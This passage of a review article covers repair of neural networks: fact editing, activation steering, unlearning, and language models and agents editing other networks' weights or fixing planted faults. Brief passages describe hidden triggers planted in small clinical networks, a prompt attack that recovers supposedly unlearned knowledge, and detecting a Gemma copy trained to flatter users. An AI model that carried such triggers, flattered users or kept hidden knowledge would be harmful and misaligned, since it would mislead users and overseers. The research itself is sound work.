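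Later work mostly supports this. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing results with editing success across the layers of two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other, so an engineer would have to test edits at several layers anyway. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes choosing the layer from gradients instead of tracing.

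Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, fine-tuned 160 different parts of Llama 3 8B, one at a time, on 1,000 facts. Nearly every part could learn the new answers, but edits in early layers carried over best to reworded questions, while edits in later layers did the least harm to the model's general abilities.

### Thousands of edits

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once. MEMIT computes one change that fits a batch of new values as closely as possible and spreads it over several layers. It can make about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods could.

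Repeated edits still damaged the models. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that models edited with ROME or MEMIT first lost other facts slowly and then broke down. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that even one ROME edit can cause such a collapse in all three models tested.

AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, tries to prevent this by restricting each change to directions that the sampled keys don't use. If every sampled key in the example above were (1, 0), AlphaEdit could change only the second column of W. Setting that column's lower entry to 3.5 gives the right value for (1, 1) and leaves the value for (1, 0) unchanged. The method protects only the sampled knowledge, and it needs unused directions, which may run out as edits accumulate.

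*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the published results for 2,000 edits. Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer in 99% of cases. After 5,000 edits, this fell to 49%, about the same as choosing between the old and new answers at random. The other three models in that test fell just as far. GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether this was a real recovery or a flaw in the test.

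AlphaEdit also failed on two newer designs after only 2,000 edits, reaching 49% on Phi-3 and 45% on Gemma 2. Gemma rescales the MLP's output before passing it on, which may distort the computed change. Edited versions of the original models often wrote incoherent text even when they gave the right answer a higher probability. Suresh and Hariharan found a bug in the text-generation code, but fixing it didn't solve the problem.

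Newer editors last longer, and Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Edits, More Stable* that the most durable ones share a step called lifelong normalisation. These editors rescale gradients using running statistics from all the edits so far, then use the rescaled gradients to compute each change. Removing this step made performance collapse immediately. Ma and colleagues prove that combining it with a penalty on large changes keeps the size of the updates bounded and makes them increasingly perpendicular to one another, so a new edit interferes less with old ones.

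*UltraEdit* (2025) introduces an editor with this step and reports stable results for up to 2 million edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) describes another approach, which penalises departures from the original weights and stayed stable for 10,000 edits on models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

### What happens when the model answers freely

Many editing scores come from tests that give the model part of the answer. Suppose an edit should make a model output "Horacio Coppola" as the name of Grete Stern's husband, and "Horacio" and "Coppola" are one token each. A test with "teacher forcing" supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step. A model that gets "Horacio" wrong is still given "Horacio" before it predicts the surname, and scores 50% if it then predicts "Coppola". The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have written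 next doesn't count.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models without the help that the usual tests give. They collected 19,249 ordinary questions, edited the model to correct the answers it had got wrong, and let it answer freely. Each edit started from the original model. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods succeeded in an average of 38.5% of cases, compared with about 96% in the usual kind of test. Results varied widely between methods. Fine-tuning succeeded in 61% of cases, ROME in 59% and GRACE in 1%.

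Much of the loss came from models that kept generating text after giving the answer. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's success rate with plain questions was 95% when the test cut off the answer at the right length, and 48% when the model had to end the answer itself. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. So an edit can correct a fact while causing a failure that a user would find worse.

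After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was 9.3%. Fine-tuning still reached 40.5%, but ROME and MEMIT were at 0.2% or below, even with a corrected version of ROME.

Several of the same researchers, in the 2025 study that fine-tuned 160 parts of Llama, later found that a simple change could avoid most of this damage. Earlier studies had trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues instead went through the whole list several times in small batches, as in ordinary training, and changed only one layer or part of one. They called this method LocFT-BF. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 edits, with free answers:

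| Method | Edited questions right | Reworded questions right | General ability (57.3 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 |

The method also worked on a model with 72 billion weights. After 100,000 edits, the model answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones correctly. Its general ability, measured as the average score on five standard tests, fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

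The comparison isn't entirely even, because LocFT-BF can revisit old facts while it learns new ones. When corrections arrive one at a time, an engineer would have to keep the full list and train on it again, though Yang, Tang and colleagues consider the extra computation acceptable. The lack of side effects is also in doubt. *KLOD* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that LocFT-BF learned 99.8% of 3,000 CounterFact edits on the same Llama model, but the model's general ability score fell from 62.1 to 41.9. LocFT-BF's developers had measured almost no loss on CounterFact. The two groups probably measured general ability differently, since their baselines differ, but that alone doesn't explain such a large drop.

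A developer who only wants up-to-date answers may not need to edit the weights. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found that looking up facts in a database and adding them to the prompt worked far better than the editing methods it tested, although each answer took more computation. Simple further training also beat those methods at scale.

Edits may not survive further training. According to *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), models kept around 80% of their original knowledge after fine-tuning on other tasks, but a smaller share of the edited facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) suggests that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it stores edits in directions that the original knowledge leaves free, and later training can use those directions too. Anyone who fine-tunes an edited model should therefore test the edits again.

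### Steering a habit

Steering suits failures that have no single wrong fact, such as flattery. An engineer collects activations from answers that show the behaviour and from answers that don't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with the behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, then change the activations of one layer at every token:

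h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction rescaled to length 1, and n adjusts the step to the layer. The strength α is positive to strengthen the behaviour and negative to weaken it. Suppose the activations average (2, 5) for flattering answers and (2, 2) for others. The difference is (0, 3), so v is (0, 1). With n = 10 and α = −0.2, steering subtracts 2 from the second activation at every token.

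Persona vectors, a 2025 method, apply steering to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can find a trait's direction from a plain-language description alone. Subtracting this direction from the activations while the model runs can counteract a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident, but it doesn't repair the weights. Developers can also monitor the trait by measuring how strongly the activations point in that direction.

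Steering one behaviour usually changes others too. Ong and colleagues searched three open models for directions that steer 67 behaviours, and found working ones for 47 to 52, depending on the model. Another language model scored the steered answers from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but much larger than the 0.007 from random directions.

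The largest pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which explained about 64% of the variation. Some effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. An engineer therefore can't predict side effects from the similarity of two directions alone, and such comparisons explained at most 23% of the variation. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how an added direction would spread to later layers and applying probes there. For the major side effects, their predictions of whether a behaviour would increase or decrease were correct in 68% to 78% of cases, and making them required no steering.

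Steering can severely damage a model's performance on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that steers Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty only when its activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. Activations for neutral text also fell on that side, so the method altered harmless answers, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test dropped by 16 points. Steering towards compassion with the same method did little harm. Steering can also stop working when prompts change, according to studies reviewed in *SteerCheck* (2026).

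A well-written prompt is often a better choice than steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They measured how strongly each method made answers express a given concept, and its side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety, among other things. No steering method both expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model and did as little damage.

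Steering is easier to adjust in strength than a prompt, and it can push a concept further if the engineer accepts the damage. The two models are small and old, and adding a concept is a different task from suppressing a fault. An engineer should still try a prompt first, and use steering only if it suppresses the fault better.

### Removing knowledge

Some repairs have to remove information from a model, such as private data or dangerous instructions. Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on the unwanted data. Refusing to answer isn't enough, because the model may still have the information.

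Light retraining often restores knowledge that a model was made to unlearn. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) made Llama 3.2 3B unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tuned it on 10% or 30% of them. The model also recovered a substantial part of the rest. Even harmless training restored some of the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes an attack that recovered 54% of the removed knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompts, without changing the weights. It concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

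The best way to check whether a model has unlearned something is to compare it with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that harmless fine-tuning shouldn't teach the retrained model the missing facts, while unlearned models tend to recover them. Few engineers can afford to train that second model. The rest can briefly fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on unrelated data, then ask it about the removed facts again.

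## Language models that edit another network's weights

In the repair methods described so far, a person or a fixed algorithm decides how to change the weights. In late 2026, researchers began to use general-purpose language models for this work. On 2 November, Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published experiments in which GPT-6 Astra read, fixed and wrote other networks. They call this weight-space programming. Astra couldn't train the networks or use gradients, so it had to reason out every change, sometimes with the help of short programs.

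### What Astra had to work with

The experiments gave Astra very different resources. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, lists them one by one, and Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorts the results by how strong the evidence is. These are the main ones:

| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read: name the game a network plays | 17,000 | The weights as text | 4 of 4 right |
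| Read: name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | The weights as text | 3 of 3 right |
| Read: pick the copy of Gemma 3 that flatters users | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Fix: a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | The weights as text and a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Fix: Qwen's mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 rounds of test runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
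| Fix: Gemma 3's mathematics | 270 million | Python and 50 rounds of test runs | Score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7% |
| Write: networks that play simple video games | 20,000 | No tools or test runs | Far better than a trained network in one game, slightly or clearly worse in two |

Honnibal objects that the summary of the work treats two techniques as one. Astra worked directly from raw numbers only on small networks. For every real language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, as human engineers do.

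The small networks were also easier to read than it sounds, because each received a 10 × 10 grid with labelled kinds of object, such as "agent" and "moving objects". If the weights for the agent are large only along the bottom row, the agent is probably a paddle, and the game is probably Breakout. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) drew these weights as heatmaps with three lines of Python and thinks a person could recognise at least three of the four games from them. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) found that a model small enough for a laptop could also interpret such weights.

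In the reading task closest to debugging a chatbot, Astra had to identify which of two copies of Gemma 3 had learned to agree with its users. It failed in all four attempts. When it could also see attention patterns, which show how much the network draws on each earlier word, it chose correctly for all three pairs it was given, but Maier points out that guessing would achieve this one time in eight.

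The car task is a better example of a repair. The car had to reverse before jumping over a strip, which the trained network never did in 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's weights in a single try, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 tests. The measurement is solid, but it covers only one task and one edit.

Writing networks from scratch is less relevant to debugging. For Breakout, Astra worked out a rule (calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there), then translated it into weights. Maier considers this a real ability but not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. A fair comparison would also include the same rule written as ordinary code.

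### Repairing small clinical networks

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested the method on more faults and compared it with ordinary repairs. Their networks screen requests for radiotherapy plans. They should send a request to a physicist if it breaks any of four rules, and to automated planning otherwise. Most of the networks had only 433 parameters, counting both weights and biases (the constants that units add to their totals). The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the rules and the parameters but no data, tools or test runs.

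Nusrat and Nusrat planted the flaws through the training data. In one set of networks, every training request that broke the rule about the jawbone also broke the rule about the maximum dose. A network could therefore get every training request right by learning only the dose rule. It would then miss requests that broke only the jawbone rule, and tests drawn from the same data wouldn't reveal this.

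Another flaw shifted a threshold. A request should go to a physicist if its limit for the spinal cord is lower than the lowest dose achievable for that patient. The faulty networks reacted only when the gap between the two doses was about 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose) or more. In these networks, a unit that measures the gap switches on at −10b/w gray, where b is its bias and w is its weight for the lowest achievable dose. With b = −0.25 and w = 1, the unit switches on at 2.5 gray and misses smaller gaps. Setting b to 0 moves this point to 0. Opus calculated such points from the weights and repaired the networks by changing the biases of one to three units.

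Opus found the flaw in 16 of 18 faulty networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of 3 parameters. In 14 cases, the repair broke no correct decisions among about 420,000 test requests. The other two repairs broke 2 and 18 correct decisions. The two flaws Opus missed were hidden triggers, where the network ignored a missing organ outline if another measurement fell in a narrow range.

Fine-tuning repaired all 18 networks, including those with triggers, and took 0.6 seconds of computation per run. It changed nearly every parameter and broke a median of 32 correct decisions. A gentler version took about three seconds and broke a median of three. Fine-tuning relied on 200,000 correctly labelled requests, including the kind each network got wrong. These labels were easy to produce in this case because a short program can apply the four rules. The same program could check all 21 networks,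 including three healthy ones, in 0.4 seconds and identify every faulty one.

The advantage of Opus's repairs is that most were small enough to check by hand. A physicist can look at three changed numbers and know that the rest of the network is unchanged. Opus also didn't know what kind of flaw to look for. Simple statistics, such as which inputs had unusually small weights, found the same flaws except the trigger, but Nusrat and Nusrat already knew what the flaws were when they chose those statistics.

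Opus's results on five healthy networks would worry a hospital. It declared only two of them healthy without being pressed for an answer. It tentatively cleared a third, raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Its edit to the fourth network turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones.

Some successful repairs also contained weights as large as 20 million. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran with 16-bit numbers. In most of these cases, the score became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including those a physicist needed to see. Engineers therefore have to test a repair at the numerical precision the network will use.

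### How the Qwen edit works

Qwen3.5-0.8B is nearly two million times larger than those clinical networks, so Astra couldn't read its weights as text. It had a Python session with access to the weights and could ask for 50 rounds of test runs, each with up to hundreds of practice problems. The instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it. Astra's approach, as reconstructed by several of its critics, was roughly this:

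1. Look at Qwen's answers to practice problems and confirm that many of them repeat themselves until they reach the limit of 32,768 tokens.
2. Write short pairs of texts, one repetitive and one normal, and compare Qwen's activations for the two. The difference gives a direction, u, associated with repetition.
3. Find units in the MLPs of two layers, 15 and 19, that push the activations in this direction.
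4. Change the output weights of 64 units in each layer, test the result on practice problems, and adjust.

Each of these units has a column of weights, w, which determines what it adds to the layer's output when it is active. Astra replaced each column with:

new w = w − c u (uᵀw)

The number uᵀw measures how far the column w extends along the unit vector u. Multiplying it by u gives the part of the column that lies along u. With c = 1, the formula removes this part and leaves the rest unchanged. But Astra used c = 6, which reverses the part along u and makes it five times as large.

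Suppose u is (1, 0) and a unit's column is (0.2, 0.5), so the unit pushes slightly towards repetition. With c = 1, the column becomes (0, 0.5), which removes the push. With c = 6, it becomes (0.2 − 1.2, 0.5) = (−1, 0.5), so the unit pushes away from repetition, while its other contribution stays at 0.5. The edit changed 128 columns of 1,024 weights each in this way, or 131,072 weights in total, which is 0.016% of the model.

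*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this edit is a special case of steering. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, whereas this edit adds one that depends on the activations. The more strongly the 64 units would have pushed towards repetition, the more strongly the edited units push against it. The change is stored in the weights, so it needs no extra software during inference.

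Before the edit, 93% of answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, reached the token limit. After it, 33% did. The score on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. Astra had been working on mathematics, but the score on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%, so the loops evidently affected other tasks too.

*'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that finding the edit took 158 turns of conversation, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage. It may also have taken some luck. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each number of test rounds, and when Astra had 25 rounds instead of 50, the edited model scored only 14.1% on MATH-500.

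Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have done the same as Astra, using known steering methods. That seems right about the general approach, but Astra's version was unusually good. *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) tested a textbook version of the edit, using a direction taken from looping and productive parts of Qwen's own answers. That version scored 27.4% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for Astra's edit in the same test. The invented text pairs may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues found them substantially more effective than real answers.

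### What a change of settings achieves

Maier noticed that the original work didn't compare the edit with cheaper ways of stopping loops. Yang and colleagues made this comparison. They rebuilt the edit exactly from the published files and tried eight decoding fixes, which change how the software generates text but leave the weights alone. In thinking mode, Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, and most of the loops occur there. The table shows the results on MATH-500, with four attempts at each problem:

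| Change | Right | Finished | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 7.1% | 30,900 |
| Ask the model not to repeat itself | 7.9% | 7.1% | 30,800 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 | 17.6% | 18.0% | 29,600 |
| Penalise repeated tokens | 22.8% | 25.0% | 27,000 |
| End the thinking after 8,192 tokens | 33.4% | 34.2% | 10,900 |
| End the thinking when a program detects a loop | 33.6% | 34.1% | 10,900 |
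| Make the token that ends the thinking more likely | 39.6% | 47.5% | 18,800 |
| Thinking off, limit of 8,192 tokens | 43.3% | 67.7% | 3,800 |
| Thinking off, full limit | 48.6% | 85.9% | 8,300 |
| Astra's edit | 51.7% | 69.1% | 21,900 |

Some answers count as right although the model reached the limit before finishing, so the first percentage can be higher than the second.

Switching thinking off, which takes one setting, therefore recovers 93% of the edit's gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that Qwen comes with thinking off by default. The low starting score is also partly due to the temperature of 0.6. Qwen's developers recommend 1.0, and that change alone more than doubles the score.

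A higher token limit hardly helps. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 81,920 tokens, the unedited model finished just 1 of the 454 answers it had previously failed to finish. Goedecke, by contrast, describes the loops as a problem that begins after 32,000 tokens, which would mean that only long problems fail.

The edit still has an advantage when a user wants a single answer. If unfinished answers count as wrong, the edited model's single answers are more accurate than those under the best decoding fix by 3.1 percentage points on MATH-500, 9.3 on GSM8K and 8.6 on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Switching thinking off stops the loops but also loses the benefit of long reasoning. On MATH-500 problems that both versions finish, the edited model answers 77.5% correctly, compared with 65.2% for the unedited model with thinking off.

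The MATH-500 lead is small, though. Takehi and colleagues measured 48.1% for the same edit that scored 51.7% here, a larger gap than the one between the edit and the best setting. The edited model also uses 2.6 times as many tokens on MATH-500 as the unedited one with thinking off, and 7.8 times as many on GSM8K. Using those tokens to generate four shorter answers without thinking, then taking the most common one, gets 56.1% on MATH-500, which beats the edit, and about the same as the edit on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, the edit stays at least 5.5 points ahead.

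Yang and colleagues gave the task to two other language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which also found such edits, but worse ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's edits raised the MATH-500 score by 35 points and Claude Opus 5.5's raised it by 26, while switching thinking off raised it by 41.

### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

A higher score can mean that a repair *released* an ability the model already had, or that it *added* a new one. Takehi and colleagues themselves wrote that stopping the loops lets Qwen finish answers it could already work out. Yang and colleagues tested this directly:

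1. Find the problems on which the unedited model loops in all four attempts. There were 426 of these in MATH-500.
2. Let the unedited model try each of them 32 times, four times under each decoding fix. A problem is "within reach" if it gets at least one finished answer right.
3. See how many of the edited model's correct answers are to problems within reach.

The edited model gave 747 correct answers to these problems, and 97.7% of them were within reach. On GSM8K the share was 99.3%.

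These percentages prove less than they seem to. As a comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen on correct solutions from a model with 9 billion weights, which should teach the copies something new. About 97% of their correct answers on MATH-500 also counted as within reach. Most problems that a slightly better model can solve are ones that the weaker model solves occasionally, so this measure can easily miss a new ability.

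The problems *outside* the reach are more informative. MATH-500 and GSM8K happened to have 101 each. Yang and colleagues gave every model 32 attempts at these problems and counted how many it solved at least once:

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 36 | 41 |
| Unedited, thinking off | 55 | 59 |
| Fine-tuned on the larger model's solutions | 44–52 | 72–73 |

The unedited model with thinking off solved more of these problems than the edited model in both tests, even after Yang and colleagues corrected for how many answers each model finished. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned copies did clearly better, so the test can detect a new ability, and it detected none from the edit. On MATH-500, the test couldn't detect even the effect of that fine-tuning, so it might have missed a small new ability. Yang and colleagues also can't rule out that the edit made as many as 8 of 185 out-of-reach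 MMLU-Pro questions solvable.

Removing an obstacle can improve a model's score only as far as the model's underlying ability allows. On a set of medical exam questions, just 48.7% of the answers the unedited Qwen finishes are correct. Astra's edit increased Qwen's score on these questions by 3.5 points, compared with 2.0 points from raising the temperature.

Before changing any weights, an engineer can often tell which case applies by looking at finished and unfinished answers separately. Qwen finished only 7.1% of its MATH-500 answers but got 98.6% of those right, which points to an obstacle. The 98.6% overestimates the accuracy to expect after a repair, because the problems Qwen finished were probably easier than the rest. If a model finishes nearly all its answers and most of them are wrong, stopping loops won't help.

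## How well agents and scripts find planted faults

Measuring recovery requires a healthy version of the network, so researchers often test repair methods on networks they have damaged on purpose. Because they know what they changed, they can judge the diagnosis separately from the repair. They can also include undamaged networks to see whether a method makes unnecessary repairs. Researchers had already used planted faults to test heatmaps, and in November 2026 several groups used them to test language models that edit weights.

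### Faults from moving a model between systems

Li and colleagues gave four public vision models faults that can arise when engineers move a model into a new system. Two classify photographs, one labels every pixel with a kind of object, and one, the detector, draws boxes around objects.

| Where the fault lies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Preparation of the images | Red and blue swapped; brightness inverted; image rotated by 90° |
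| Stored weights | Kernels flipped; axes in the wrong order; a layer's input channels shuffled; two neighbouring blocks exchanged; eight rows overwritten with noise; stored statistics reset |
| Reading of the outputs | Class numbers shifted by one; box coordinates in the wrong order; the score for "background" raised by a constant |

A kernel is a small grid of weights that a network slides across an image, and a channel is the map of results that one kernel produces.

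An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the repairs. It could read all the weights and run the model 50 times, each time on a batch of up to 200 or 500 images, but it had no gradients and no undamaged copy of the model. It had to decide whether there was a fault, name it, and submit a change to the weights. It didn't know whether the model was damaged, except in the opening round.

In 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 damaged models, with at least 80% recovery, and edited none of the 21 sound ones. Success depended almost entirely on the diagnosis. The agent repaired 115 of the 124 models for which it named the right fault in the right place, 8 of the 25 for which its diagnosis was partly correct, and none of the 13 for which it was wrong. A language model judged the diagnoses, and a second one rechecked 156 of them and agreed on all but two.

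### Finding the damaged layer

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance that each channel had during training. On similar images, a healthy network should produce roughly the same values again. An agent or a script can therefore run the model on new images and calculate, for every such layer:

d = median over channels of |log(measured variance / stored variance)|

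The logarithm gives a doubled variance the same weight as a halved one, and the median keeps a few unusual channels from dominating. Suppose the ratios for three channels are 1.1, 0.9 and 1. The absolute logarithms are about 0.10, 0.11 and 0, so their median, d, is 0.10. If the ratios in the next layer are 3, 0.25 and 2.5, d jumps to 1.10. The damage probably lies at or just before the earliest layer with such a jump. Later layers may also have high values, but only because they receive distorted input.

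The vision transformer, one of the two classifiers, stores no such statistics. Of the 12 cases in which the agent found no fault, 9 involved the transformer and 3 involved the detector. To test whether the missing statistics caused this, Li and colleagues gave the agent statistics from the undamaged transformer. It then repaired 8 of 12 damaged copies and overlooked none. Without the statistics, it repaired 4 of the same 12 and overlooked 4.

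Three scripts given the same statistics tried to correct the activations, but they repaired none of the 12 faulty copies. A simple detection script flagged all 12, but also flagged one of three sound copies. Detecting a fault is therefore fairly easy to automate when good statistics are available. Diagnosing the fault was harder, and the agent did it better than the scripts.

Stored statistics can also be misleading. The detector's stored statistics don't match its activations, and recalculating them for the healthy detector lowers its accuracy score from 0.38 to about 0.12. The agent repaired none of the three detectors with flipped kernels, although it repaired all nine other models whose only fault was flipped kernels. The mismatch is a likely reason, but nobody has tested this by correcting the statistics.

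Sometimes the agent found other evidence in the weights. In one set of models, Li and colleagues flipped the kernels of six layers and then recalculated all the statistics, so that stored and measured values agreed everywhere. The agent still repaired all three copies, after noticing that the pattern of large and small weights in these kernels was a mirror image of the pattern in other layers. Each repair took 47 or 48 of the 50 permitted runs.

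Another clue was the sum of the biases in the last layer. With the usual loss, the gradient for a class's bias is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradients always add up to zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes the sum of the biases, which starts near zero. In the damaged detectors the sum was 6.03, close to the true offset of 6, and nearly all of it was in the "background" class. Two of three runs found the fault this way without using any labelled images.

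### Which faults can be undone exactly

Flipping a kernel twice restores it, so an agent that knows which kernels are flipped can repair them perfectly. Exchanged blocks and swapped box coordinates can also be restored by repeating the swap. Correcting for inverted images takes slightly more algebra. If a unit should compute wx + b but receives 1 − x instead of x, changing its weight to −w and its constant to b + w makes it compute −w(1 − x) + b + w, which equals wx + b.

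A shuffled layer also still contains all its original weights, but the agent has to work out their order. With 256 channels, the number of possible orders has more than 500 digits, so the agent can't try them all. It has to match each channel to its counterpart in the preceding layer by comparing weights or activations, and any mistakes leave the repair incomplete. In the pixel-labelling model, the agent located the shuffled layer in all three runs but recovered the order in only one. In the other two, it switched off the damaged part, which recovered 27% and 29% of the loss.

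Resetting the stored statistics destroys information, because the original values came from training images that the agent didn't have. Estimates from new images recovered 59% to 72% of what the detector had lost.

One fault can also hide another. When a model had a shuffled layer and one flipped kernel, the agent usually dealt with the shuffled layer and attributed the remaining loss to noise or unusual images. It never found the flipped kernel in nine runs on the transformer or three on the pixel-labelling model.

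Most of these difficulties disappear if the original model is still available, because comparing its weights and outputs with those of the damaged copy directly reveals most conversion errors. Li and colleagues recommend making this comparison before using an agent or a script.

### What an agent adds to a script

After the main rounds, Li and colleagues wrote the best script they could, using what they had learned from the faults and the agent's solutions. The script picks out suspicious layers with the variance test and tries a list of possible corrections. It accepts a correction only if the score rises by at least one percentage point on each half of the labelled images.

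Of 48 damaged pixel-labelling and detection models, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33. Neither edited any of the six sound models. The script repaired the detector with six flipped layers, where the agent had failed to find the fault in 36 runs. So an engineer who knows which faults to expect doesn't need an agent.

The result was very different for five new types of fault, such as reversed signs, kernels shifted by one position, and pairs of exchanged classes. The agent repaired all 15 models, typically after four runs, although Li and colleagues had predicted 9 to 12. The script repaired 4, but they had chosen these faults because the script didn't cover them. Five more checks would have let it repair them all, but someone would have had to think of the faults in advance, which the agent doesn't require.

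An agent can also help improve a script. When the agent finds a new kind of fault, an engineer can add a check for it to the script. The script can then look for that fault in seconds or minutes, compared with up to an hour for an agent, and will give the same answer every time.

Generic remedies were riskier than either. Fine-tuning all the weights on the few hundred labelled images lowered the accuracy of classifiers that had no fault by 1.9 to 13 percentage points, whereas none of the agent's edits lowered a score by more than 0.03 points.

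To test whether the agent was relying on its memory of these public models, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, rearranged its channels without changing what it computes, and planted faults in copies of it. The agent repaired 8 of 9 copies, so it wasn't simply recalling the published weights, though it may have used general knowledge of such networks.

### Faults designed to resist repair

Faro and colleagues made diagnosis much harder. They had language models plant two or three faults in each of 42 public networks, which have between 1 and 230 million weights and handle text, images, speech and other data. The faults move weights, reorder them or change their signs, and had to meet these conditions:

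- The damaged weights look normal on their own.
- Undoing any one of the faults recovers less than 20% of the loss.
- Shortcuts, such as deleting the damaged part or refitting a layer, recover less than 50%.
- An exact or nearly exact repair is possible with the tools and time that the agents get.

Each agent had 25 minutes and 50 test runs, and could change at most 3% of the weights, without gradients. The instructions didn't mention any damage. They gave the network's score and the higher score of "another network with the same architecture", which was really the undamaged original. Nineteen language models attempted every network twice. These are some of the results:

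| Model | Average recovery | Networks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16% | 5% |
| Qwen4 Max | 10% | 1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4% | 0% |

No model repaired 11 of the networks. But progress has been fast, since no model released before September 2026 repaired more than one.

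Claude Opus 5.5 repaired about two of these 42 networks per attempt, but three quarters of the damaged models in the earlier tests by Li and colleagues. The time limit and the difference in faults probably both contributed. Most models in the earlier tests had one fault, and correcting it raised the score at once. An agent's success rate on planted faults is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the faults.

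### Why agents undo correct edits

Thirteen of the 19 models found at least part of the damage in two thirds or more of their attempts. An attempt counted if the model edited a damaged block of weights, or named a damaged layer and the right kind of fault. This measure is fairly generous because many layers contained damage. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 named a layer, it picked a damaged one 84% of the time, compared with 63% for random choice. Sonnet repaired under 4% of the networks.

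The most common failure was to make a correct edit and then undo it. In 85% of these cases, the edit had not raised the score because the other faults were still there. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept about half of the correct edits that brought no immediate gain, while most other models kept a quarter to a third. In one text classifier, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 found the same fault. Astra kept its correction because the repaired layers resembled the healthy ones, and it went on to repair the network. Fable dropped its correction when the score did not improve.

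The practical lesson is to look for evidence other than the final score, such as whether a layer's activations have become more normal.

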